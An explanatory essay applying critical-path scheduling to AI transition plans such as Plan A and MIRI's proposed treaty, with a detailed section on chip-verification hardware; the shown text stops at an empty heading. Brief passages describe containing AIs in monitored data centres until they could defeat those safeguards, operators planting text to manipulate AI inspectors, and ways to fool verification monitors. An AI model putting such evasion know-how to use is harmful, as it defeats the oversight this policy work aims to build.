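# Critical-path dependencies in AI transition plans: why safeguards fail together when timelines shorten

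## What a transition plan is and how critical-path analysis works

A transition plan is a published proposal for how companies or governments should get from today's AI to AI far more capable than people without catastrophe. Many of the steps in such a plan are useless until others are complete. For example, a plan might include a treaty in which the United States and China each promise not to train AI systems above a certain size. Neither government trusts the other, so each wants equipment inside the other's data centres (the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI) that would detect violations. If engineers need two more years to get that equipment working, nobody could check compliance until then, even if the governments signed tomorrow, and better diplomacy would not shorten the wait.

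At least one detailed plan has this structure. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released the year-by-year scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026 under the name Plan A. In the scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, the two countries strike a deal in 2029 and hold back superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. The aim, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is to spread development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. But the deal depends on technology for monitoring data centres that nobody has ready. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it is one to two years away.

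Every safeguard in such a plan has a deadline, which is the date when AI reaches the capability that the safeguard is meant to handle. Timeline compression is a cut in the time left before that deadline because AI progresses faster than the plan assumed. The steps in the plan still take as long as before. For example, a contractor who needs a year to install monitoring devices still needs a year after the forecasts change. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so the same plan could be finished years early or far too late.

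### From chemical plants to critical paths

Engineers worked out how to reason about plans of this kind in the late 1950s. In December 1956, the chemical company DuPont asked Morgan Walker, one of its engineers, to look into scheduling construction projects. Walker soon began working with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) tell the story of the critical path method (CPM) in *The origins of CPM*.

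Kelley and Walker (1959) set out the method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. They first separated planning from scheduling, which managers had previously done together. Planning determines which jobs a project contains and what order they must come in, and scheduling then assigns dates to them. Each job was drawn as an arrow, and arrows were joined head to tail wherever one job had to finish before another could start. To build the diagram, planners asked of each job what came immediately before it, what came immediately after it and what could be done at the same time.

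Once each job has a duration, two sweeps of arithmetic do most of the work. The forward pass starts at time zero and finds how early each step could happen. The backward pass starts at the finish date and finds how late each step could happen without pushing that date back. In symbols simple enough for a spreadsheet:

- earliest start = the largest earliest finish among the steps it depends on
- latest finish = the smallest latest start among the steps that depend on it
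- float = latest start − earliest start

Float is how long a step can slip without delaying the finish. If a project is scheduled to finish as early as possible, some steps have no float, and a month's delay in any of them delays the whole project by a month. Those steps always form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called the critical path. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, still defines it this way in its *Ten Best Practices* for schedules, as the path of longest duration, which determines the earliest completion date.

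Kelley and Walker called it the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from a US Navy team that began work on 27 January 1958 on the programme for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, with some 3,000 contractors and agencies to coordinate. Kelley and colleagues maintain that the two groups did not know of each other. The Navy's method, PERT, used much the same network but gave more weight to uncertainty. According to the U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), engineers gave optimistic (a), most likely (m) and pessimistic (b) durations for each step, and the team took (a + 4m + b) / 6 as the expected time.

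The Polaris missile programme made PERT famous, but it is poor evidence that the method works. In *The Polaris System Development*, Sapolsky says PERT served as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. Elsewhere, Sapolsky writes that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success and that the Navy office cultivated the myth that it did.

DuPont's record is more persuasive, though the figures come from the inventors. Kelley and Walker report that on a $10 million chemical plant, their team calculated that only seven of 156 deliveries were critical, and that the company's regular schedulers had overlooked three of the seven. About a tenth of the jobs were critical. Because only those jobs needed hurrying, the calculated schedule saved two months at no cost, and a further two for 1% more in variable direct costs. At DuPont's works in Louisville,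 where crews overhauled the plant several times a year, the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis. Crews had done these overhauls many times before, unlike the work of inventing a new device. The method's more modest benefit, finding the few late items that matter and that nobody was watching, does carry over to AI. Kelley later judged that 90% of the value comes from just drawing the network intelligently and calculating early times, late times and float.

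### The treaty, worked through

The tasks in the treaty from the opening form a small network. The durations below are in months and are illustrative. The device work follows the order suggested in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025): development and pilot programmes, then attempts by expert teams to defeat the equipment, then manufacture and adoption.

| Step | Depends on | Duration | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
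|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the verification device | nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Test it | design | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Install it | test | 12 | 18 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Negotiate the treaty text | nothing | 18 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Bring the treaty into operation | installation and text | 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 33 | 0 |

On the forward pass, the designers finish at month 12, the testers at month 18 and the installers at month 30. The diplomats start at once and have a text by month 18. Bringing the treaty into operation has to wait for both the installers and the diplomats, so it starts at month 30 and ends at month 33. On the backward pass, this last step must start by month 30 to finish at month 33, so the diplomats could finish as late as month 30. They need 18 months, so they could start a year late, which gives the negotiation 12 months of float.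 The critical path runs through the work on the device and is 33 months long.

The negotiation is also the longest single step in the plan, but shortening it does not change the date. If the diplomats finish in nine months instead of 18, the treaty still comes into operation at month 33. If the installers save four months, it comes into operation at month 29. Each month saved on the device brings the date forward by a month, up to 12 months. At that point both chains take 18 months, the treaty comes into operation at month 21, and any further gain requires shortening both chains.

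If AI reaches the dangerous capability 36 months from now, the plan meets that deadline with three months to spare, and its latest start date (the deadline minus the length of the chain) is three months away. If compression moves the deadline to 24 months, the plan misses it by nine, and the designers should have begun nine months ago. At month 24, the treaty text has been ready for half a year, but the installers are only halfway through the data centres. A backward pass from month 24 shows that the diplomats have three months of float, while every step in the device chain is nine months behind, so a minister who asked only the diplomats would be told that work was ahead of schedule.

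This analysis depends on drawing the right arrows between tasks. GAO warns that unreasonably high float can indicate missing logic, so a year of float on a treaty negotiation is somewhat suspicious. Perhaps the diplomats cannot usefully start until the designers know what the device will measure. Adding an arrow from design to negotiation means the talks run from month 12 to month 30 and have no float. The finish is still month 33, but a delay in the talks now pushes it back as much as an equal delay in the factory.

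An arrow can also overstate a dependency. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access, such as inspectors counting chips in data centres, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. If both governments would accept inspectors and could train them by the time the text was ready, a narrower treaty could be in operation at month 21, ahead of even the 24-month deadline. So it matters a great deal whether a dependency is hard, meaning the second step is impossible or worthless without the first, or soft, meaning planners can relax it if they accept some drawback. In this case, the drawback is letting a rival's inspectors into one's data centres.

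The claim to test against real plans is that when time shrinks, a chain of dependent steps breaks at its slowest link and the later safeguards fail with it. If a plan has six safeguards, five of them need the sixth, and the sixth is late, the plan has no working safeguards at the deadline. The treaty example shows how this claim could be too strong or too loose. It holds in full only for hard dependencies, and the inspectors show that some dependencies only look hard. "Slowest link" also has to mean a step that holds up the longest chain, rather than the longest single step in the plan, which in the treaty example was the diplomats' work.

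### Where the method fits AI strategy badly

DuPont and the Navy each had someone in charge. Kelley and Walker wanted a single master plan so that managers could step in only where the work departed from it. Nobody manages the arrival of very capable AI this way. No official can move chip engineers from one company's product to a treaty device for two governments. The method also assumes that there are enough people for whatever schedule it produces, but Kelley and Walker describe a project that turned out to need 27 mechanics when only eight were available, which lengthened its critical path by about a fifth. They advised against drawing such shortages into the network as arrows, because doing so hides the other orders in which the work could be done. The same advice applies to the treaty, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives scarcity as the reason for its suggested order,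 which makes the best use of organisations with little time to spare for the later stages. The arrow from testing to manufacture therefore partly reflects a shortage of people, and having more of them might allow a different order.

Durations are a worse problem. The U.S. Navy team conceded that research is hard to schedule because the work is intellectual, pioneering projects have few precedents, and unpredictable results keep forcing changes to the plan. Its three estimates per step only partly addressed this. Kelley and Walker objected that calculating with expected times makes every date come out too early. Suppose the device chain and the negotiation each take either 18 or 30 months, independently and with even odds. Each averages 24 months, so a chart of averages has the last step starting at month 24. But that step has to wait for the slower chain, which takes 30 months in three cases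 out of four, so the average wait is actually 27 months. The error grows as more chains meet at one point, and transition plans have many such points.

Some steps may have no duration because nobody can do them. Even a pessimistic estimate in PERT assumes that the step will be finished. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that could run AI systems but not train them, which would make a ban on large training runs much easier to check. They acknowledge that such chips may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" to make secure against a determined state. A planner can still write "24 months" beside that step and calculate a finish date, but it would be more honest to draw a fallback beside the step and calculate the finish date for both.

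The last difficulty is the deadline. A safeguard that arrives three months after the AI it was meant for may be useless, whereas a chemical plant that opens three months late still works, though the delay costs its owner money. Kelley and Walker could choose the finish date by weighing it against cost, but in an AI transition plan the technology determines it. Governments can try to move the date, and some plans include pacing, which means deliberately delaying the development of AI of a given capability. But pacing has its own dependencies. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal between the United States and China. The monitoring equipment that makes the deal possible therefore has to be ready on the original timetable, and only the steps after the deal get the extra ten years.

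## Charting the dependencies in a published plan

Anyone charting an AI transition plan usually has only the published text, which may leave much of the order of events unstated, whereas DuPont's planners could ask a foreman what had to be in place before a pump was installed. The procedure below turns such a text into a network like the one for the treaty.

1. List the outcomes the plan is supposed to produce, worded so that each is either true or false on a given day. "Inspectors can detect a large training run" qualifies. "Stronger international cooperation" does not, because nobody could tell when it was finished.
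2. Ask of each outcome what must already be true before it can happen. Ask the same of every answer, and stop at things that somebody could begin today.
3. Draw an arrow for each answer, and write beside it why the later step has to wait.
4. Classify each arrow as hard or soft.
5. Give each step a duration and note who supplied the number. If nobody has, leave the space empty, because a guess written there will soon look like data.

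The second step, working backwards from the outcomes, matters most. People who write plans tend to start from measures they favour and describe where those lead, so they can leave out a step that nobody favours. A planner who works backwards has to write down what comes before every outcome, even if it is only a question mark.

### Why a step has to wait

Most dependencies in AI transition plans are one of four kinds. Some are physical: nobody can install chips in a monitored data centre until it is built. Others are evidential, as when a company cannot argue that a model is safe until it has test results. Trust dependencies arise when a rival will not sign an agreement without proof that the other side is complying. Legal dependencies arise when an agency lacks a power it needs, such as the power to make a company publish its training methods.

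The reason for a dependency determines who can relax it. A frightened legislature can grant powers in a week, and two leaders can decide to trust each other with less proof than their advisers wanted, but nobody can waive the need for a building that hasn't been built. Dependencies on evidence are the most treacherous, because a regulator can accept weaker evidence and let the next step go ahead on time without the AI being any safer.

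An arrow is soft if people could carry out the later step in a weaker form without the earlier one, and that weaker form would still serve the step's purpose. Otherwise, the arrow is hard.

A central part of Plan A shows why the second question matters. The AI Futures Project wants "total research transparency", under which outsiders could see almost everything an AI company's own researchers see, including training code and experimental results. Customers' data and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) would stay secret. Regulators would then write rules based on what everyone could see. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) expects governments to settle for a weaker system built on outside auditors. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and had just finished a months-long assessment of the risk that AI companies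 lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all of it.

The weaker form of transparency exists and works for some purposes. METR asked whether any model reasoned in a form humans cannot read, and all four companies said none did. Auditors could enforce a rule on that point, but they are much less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to ask about. The arrow from transparency to regulation is therefore soft for enforcing known rules but nearly hard for discovering which rules are needed. A planner who marks a dependency as "soft" on a chart should also note the purpose.

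### Plan A, worked backwards

Plan A ends in 2040 with a superintelligence that people have good reason to trust. Researchers must first solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers, as able as humans and thinking 100 times as fast, might need only a few years.

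The plan therefore needs many capable AIs before it can finish the alignment work. In the scenario, companies build them by the mid-2030s and then pause at about the level of top human experts. Using them safely requires data centres that an AI with bad aims could not escape. Training them requires the two governments to have lifted the earlier pause that opens the deal. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, then the whole world stops new training runs, and after long negotiations training resumes under research transparency.

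The scenario has training resume in January 2030, at most a year after the deal. But Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that if the governments were plainly not confident that they could prevent the theft of model weights, they could stay paused until they were. The plan does, to some extent, need them to agree eventually on whether such theft is possible. On a chart, resuming training is a gate, a point where work may continue only if a stated condition is met, and the date beside it is only illustrative.

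The table lists the main arrows.

| Later step | What must come first | Ground | Hard or soft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new training | Both governments agree and declare their data centres | Trust | Soft: cruder checks can serve for a while | 2029 in the scenario |
| Resume training | Monitoring equipment works | Trust | Soft, but costly | One to two years to develop (*Introducing Plan A*) |
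| Resume training | Governments agree on whether thieves could take the weights | Evidential | Nearly hard | Open-ended (Larsen) |
| Resume training | Companies must open their research | Legal | Soft for enforcing known rules | January 2030 in the scenario |
| Put expert-level AIs to work on alignment | Data centres can contain them | Physical and evidential | Hard | Mid-2030s in the scenario |
| Build superintelligence | Researchers have solved alignment | Evidential | Hard | A few years with AI help (Rodriguez and Cox) |

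The classification of the monitoring equipment follows *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which says that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier, slower, more frantic and more expensive, but would still recommend the plan.

Waiting at a gate is also risky. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within its first ten years, which is about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The governments can extend the opening pause by a year if they are unsure about theft, but at that rate the extra year carries about a 7% chance that the deal will collapse or seriously degrade.

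### Starting with a crude deal

Plan A splits the agreement into two stages, which avoids most of the wait for monitoring equipment that delayed the treaty in the earlier example. Cotra describes the idea as cobbling together "a crude stopgap deal in a rush" and then building it into a mature and robust one.

The stopgap is a ban on all new training. This is easier to check than a limit on some training, because inspectors only have to establish that chips are running existing models, not judge what a training run contains or how dangerous its product will be. Governments can sign a deal in this weaker form without the finished equipment, and the weaker deal is enough if its purpose is to gain the year or two that the equipment needs. By the test, the arrow from equipment to first deal is now soft. A stricter dependency remains later in the plan, when governments want to allow some training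 again and need to tell the safe kind from the dangerous kind.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its author's odds of a "great future" under three policies: 95% for a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh caps on computing power, and 20% for no slowdown. The caps in the second policy don't exempt safety research, because nobody can distinguish it from other research. These odds are one person's guesses, and the 95% looks generous beside Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. But their order is still informative. Harsh caps alone are much better than no slowdown, and much of the benefit still depends on replacing them with a well-run Plan A.

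*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence will behave as Kennedy did in the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and use whatever means of verification exist at the time: spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. Fewer than 100 people now work full time on monitoring frontier AI. The author would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or thousandfold after an interim deal, and so recommends leaving the most elaborate equipment until then.

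That advice is reasonable for devices that no government would trust on the first day anyway, but it makes the plan depend on the interim deal surviving. If engineers started only when the governments signed and needed one to two years, an annual risk of 7% would give the deal a 7% to 13% chance of failing before they finished. The 7% annual risk is an estimate for slowdowns in general, and a hurried one that relies on satellites and spies is probably more fragile. Starting the work before the crisis would shorten the period in which the plan depends on the interim deal.

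### MIRI's agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably be fatal, and the institute proposes a much longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

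For the halt to be effective, the coalition must monitor how chips are used, which requires having located the existing chips and tracking new ones. These arrows are mostly physical and trust dependencies, and the research ban adds legal ones. Like Plan A, the proposal does not require everything on the first day, since it builds up in stages from the present situation to the full agreement.

The two charts differ most at the end. Both plans require alignment to be solved before anyone builds superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues set no date for this and envisage a halt that could last decades, so alignment research has no deadline while the halt holds. The AI Futures Project doubts that it would hold. At a constant risk of 7% a year, three in four such agreements would fail or badly degrade within twenty years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the team's position that a halt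 is preferable if the deal is stable and building more capable AIs early would be too dangerous or would not help much with safety. The team prefers Plan A if the deal is unstable and the more capable AIs would be both safe and useful. The choice between the two plans therefore depends on how long treaties last and how much an imperfectly aligned AI can help.

Delay also weakens MIRI's version. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they note that better algorithms keep raising what a model trained with 10²⁴ operations can do. The same treaty text would therefore limit AI capabilities less if governments signed it five years later.

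The estimates for partial participation are useful for the hard/soft test. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and no one enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both weaker forms are therefore feasible, but whether they serve their purpose depends on whether anyone has a use for the time gained.

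### One detailed path or several rough ones

One critical reading of Google's April 2025 safety plan breaks it into eight conditions, all of which must hold. Each may be likely on its own, but if they were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%.

Critics call such a plan depth-first because its steps follow in sequence and it fails if any of the conditions behind them is false. They would prefer breadth-first plans, in which several measures rest on different conditions. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being true, a plan that needs all three has a one-in-eight chance of working, while a plan that needs at least one of them has a seven-in-eight chance. Google's plan already has some of this breadth. Its developers would try to train the model not to pursue bad aims, and would also limit the harm it could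 do if that training failed. The plan's use of one AI to help align the next also has some breadth, since it could work if the helper is aligned, if misalignment in the helper is easy to spot, or if the helper does not need to be aligned.

Planning several routes to the same end protects against false assumptions, but it may not protect against delay. If a treaty, a domestic licensing law and a voluntary pledge among companies all rely on the same unfinished monitoring device, a delay to the device will delay all three. A planner who wants real alternatives has to trace each one back through the chart to its first steps and check that no two share a step.

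Working out one path in detail reveals steps that a vague plan hides. The AI Futures Project tests proposals with what it calls scenario scrutiny, which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds and seeing how hard that is. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test. Larsen adds that plans written to suit many possible futures are harder to judge because nobody has explored their trade-offs in even one.

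Plan A's treatment of data centres shows how a detailed plan can expose dependencies that a shorter document would have missed. The plan calls for countries to build many more data centres during the slowdown, partly so that companies can use safer but less efficient kinds of AI. If the deal collapsed, everyone would start racing again with far more computing power than before, so the plan needs a reliable way to destroy the new data centres. It proposes putting America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where each is exposed to the rival and its owner would rather destroy it than lose it. This adds another dependency, because Canada has to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing it, though Mowshowitz thinks they might if the money were good enough.

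Detail can also make a plan look more fragile than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted by Mowshowitz, felt on first reading that too many unlikely things had to go right, but later attributed this to the difficulty of the problem. Some of those things, such as the January 2030 date, are only illustrations. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, considers the plan fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, with verification and strong transparency as its core. A chart is a good way to settle such arguments, because an event with no arrow leading out of it can change without harming the rest of the plan.

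Scenario scrutiny leaves some steps untested. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the writers made China and other countries behave realistically but had America make only good choices. The American half of the first arrow is therefore a large assumption. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that politicians would first have to see AI and relations with China as a single problem, which most do not. The writers put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

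### Faults to look for

Published plans often contain dates where a chart needs durations. Four of the six times in the table are dates or open-ended. A date records when the authors want a step finished, and the forward pass cannot use it. Sometimes a plan gives only an amount of work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that alignment might take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. To turn this into a calendar estimate, the planner needs the number, speed and quality of the AI researchers. These depend on how earlier steps turn out, so the planner should record a range and the assumption behind it.

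Other steps have no owner. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use, which would undermine safety arguments that rely on studying a model before release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the American president calls Xi Jinping and they bargain and shout until they agree. One critic of the AI Futures Project objects that this is not a procedure, and that neither country is likely to expose its economy to the other without knowing how they would settle disputes. A team member replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and think the loose arrangement is still better than none. That may be true, but the step "the governments agree on a rule" recurs on the chart throughout the 2030s, and nobody can estimate how long it takes if no one is responsible for it.

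Some arrows, often those involving treaties, record only how people usually do things. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, so planners tend to assume a long negotiation followed by a long implementation. Kokotajlo offers Allied coordination in the Second World War as a better model, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact and no single moment of signature. Planners can find these arrows by asking what would go wrong if the order were reversed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which removes the arrow from a Chinese signature to American rules. The time available for this is limited by how long China would take to catch up with a stationary America, which Scher and colleagues put at around six months and *The scramble getting in position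 to pace the frontier* puts at 10 to 14. Monitoring equipment would take one to two years, so unless that work is already well under way, the sequence probably still needs a crude deal in the middle.

The most serious fault is a step that depends on the time it is supposed to gain. Suppose a planner allows six months for the monitoring equipment because thousands of engineers will be working on it. If those engineers arrive only after an interim deal, and the chart requires the equipment to be ready before that deal, each step depends on the other. The forward pass cannot start on such a loop, so charting the plan exposes a fault that can sound sensible in prose.

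Alignment contains a loop of this sort. Researchers want trustworthy AIs to help them solve alignment, but they must solve much of it before they can trust the AIs. Plan A breaks the loop by at first confining the AIs to guarded data centres and having other AIs monitor everything they do. Researchers then rely on the security and monitoring instead of on the AIs' aims, which works only while the AIs are too weak to defeat these safeguards.

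## Verification technology before treaties

The treaty example allowed engineers an illustrative 30 months to design, test and install a verification device. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping to agreed rules on AI, and most proposals do this by checking how companies use their chips. AI chips are physical objects that few companies make, unlike training data, code and finished models, which are files that anyone can copy. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that TSMC manufactures about 90% of those. Developers also need a great many chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

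### From research to an operating agreement

An idea for checking chips must go through six steps before a treaty can rely on it. Researchers look for a signal that separates permitted work from forbidden work. Engineers build a prototype that measures the signal, and a red team of experts tries to defeat it. Factories should start making the devices only after the red team finishes, because a flaw found later could mean replacing devices in every data centre. Installers then need access to the data centres to fit the devices. Finally, the governments need an operating agreement on who may inspect what and what happens after an alarm.

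Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, points out that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray striking a memory cell. If faults are common, a cheater can blame a mismatch on one. But if the inspecting government treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the treaty. Both governments therefore have to run the equipment long enough to learn its usual faults, and agree on how to decide whether a mismatch is a violation. They have to do this themselves rather than leave it to the engineers, and they cannot do it before a prototype exists.

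The first step also depends on politics, because engineers need to know which rules to check. Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system, asks companies and governments for guidance on this. Neither side can begin if governments wait to learn what engineers can check before choosing rules, while engineers wait for those rules before building. Cankaya proposes recording enough about every piece of AI work that inspectors could later test it against almost any rule. Engineers would then not have to wait for a political decision, but the equipment is harder to build.

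### A design for chips already in use

A leading near-term design comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that asks specialists to find its mistakes. Engineers would fit the system to existing data centres, largely with parts already on sale. Much of it is intended for inference, the everyday running of a finished model. In simplified form, it works like this:

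1. The operator divides its servers into units of perhaps a few hundred chips and closes each one off, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and calculates hashes from it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work back from it to the data. Only the hashes go to the inspecting government.
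3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest declaring what each stretch of traffic was, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a small sealed cluster of computers inside the same data centre.
5. The cluster checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, re-runs the declared computation to see if it gives the same result, and tests the work against the treaty's rules.
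6. Both sides receive a short verdict. If the work broke a rule, the verdict might identify only the hashes of the suspicious data.

Neither government would trust the other's electronics. Saboteurs can hide a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture, without adding or moving any circuitry. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

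The design therefore has at least three sets of computers in the sealed cluster, one chosen by each government and one by a third party, and releases a verdict only if they agree. The operator also recalculates every hash that leaves a tap, to check that the tap is not leaking secrets. The main parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal, which either side can examine in a laboratory.

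Re-running the work exactly is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the same sum done in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the details that affect rounding, including the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The cluster can then use these details to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly.

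The system is affordable because the cluster checks only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one in a hundred. The same chance of catching one who falsifies one in a thousand requires about 3,000 checks. These numbers are the same for small and huge data centres. But they hold only if every check on a false record exposes it and the records cover all the work. An operator with a second, secret data centre could pass every check.

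Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about it, could eventually replace the sealed cluster. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about 28 days, or 28 chips about a day. That is too slow for checking everything but might be practical for checking a sample. However, leading models are far larger, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

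### What each part proves

Two other checks could support the taps. In a memory challenge, inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data and request pieces of it by a deadline. A machine that has kept something else in that space cannot return them in time. The other check measures electric current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a supply cable to record a chip's current for 23.4 hours as it idled, ran models and trained them. Software that had learned only the permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, even when the operator disguised the training in one of five ways.

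| Part | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | How many chips a known building holds | Secret buildings, and what the chips are computing |
| Operator's manifest | A specific claim that inspectors can test | Any lie, until someone checks a sample |
| Network taps | The operator has not altered its traffic records | What the data mean, and anything sent by radio or along power lines |
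| Sealed re-run | The sampled work was what the operator declared | Work outside the records, and some misuse of permitted models |
| Memory challenge | The memory held nothing hidden at that moment | What it held an hour earlier |
| Current sensor | The chip's activity resembles the permitted work | Which model was running, and for what purpose |

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is a permitted model doing a forbidden job. Re-running the work would show that the right model produced the right answer, but someone would still have to judge what the answer was for. The draft proposes using AI inspectors to make that judgment, though an operator could plant text that manipulates them.

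Large training runs are harder to monitor with the taps because their chips exchange far more data than chips serving customers. Engineers would have to either close off a whole training cluster as one unit or tap its extremely fast internal links. Amodo is studying whether tapping those links is practical. The taps are therefore better at confirming that a cluster is not training than at showing that a declared training run follows the rules.

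Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a warning is of little use if it arrives after the forbidden model has been trained and copied. Cankaya's audits happen after the event, but current sensors are much faster. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that the operator had hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. A treaty could use the sensors to raise an alarm and the sealed cluster to investigate.

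The sensors also have weaknesses. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if each of 100,000 chips triggered false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording "permitted" work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

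Inspections can deter cheating without making it impossible. The draft assumes that a treaty member wants to avoid detection, and that it will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds its expected gain. This works well when the possible gain is modest. But if a government believes that a secret lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, even a 95% chance of detection might not deter it.

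### How long it would take

Changes to the chip itself take longest. One practitioner who has discussed this with semiconductor companies estimated in 2026 that changing the die, the silicon that does the computing, takes more than two years. Even if Nvidia had accepted a finished design immediately, the first chips to include it would have been the Feynman generation, due in 2028. Adding a small controller to the circuit board around the die might take a few months. The controller could help distinguish training from running a finished model by counting how many different sets of model weights pass through, because weights change constantly only during training. Firmware, the chip's built-in software, could be changed within weeks, or more realistically one to two months.

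MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier verification research says that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. But Plan A estimates that monitoring equipment that works without trust between the two countries would take one to two years, a figure that also appears in the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

| Measure | Time | What the figure is |
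|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Almost immediate | MIRI's judgement, assuming access |
| Firmware change | One to two months | One practitioner's estimate |
| Small controller on the board | A few months | The same practitioner's estimate |
| Taps and sealed clusters | Weeks or months to deploy | Cankaya's design goal |
| Equipment that works without trust | One to two years to develop | Plan A's estimate |
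| Change to the die | More than two years | The same practitioner's estimate |

These figures measure different things. The firmware estimate leaves out the red team's work, so a team could ship an update in two months and a hostile government could defeat it the following week. Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a requirement for a finished design that does not exist. Nobody has yet built one important component, a filter in fixed circuitry that strips hidden messages out of network traffic. The draft also leaves open how to power the taps and install them securely.

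Manufacturing could also be slow. To stop an operator from smuggling data out along power lines, data centres would need filters like those that protect military secrets. Suppliers make these in small numbers and assemble them mostly by hand.

Under Plan A, training resumes in January 2030, so the verification equipment has to work by then. If engineers began a full-scale effort in December 2026, one to two years of development would end between December 2027 and December 2028. That would leave 13 to 25 months to manufacture the equipment and install it across two countries, which looks feasible. The start date is doubtful, because the effort under way in 2026 is far from full scale.

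### Pilots in 2026

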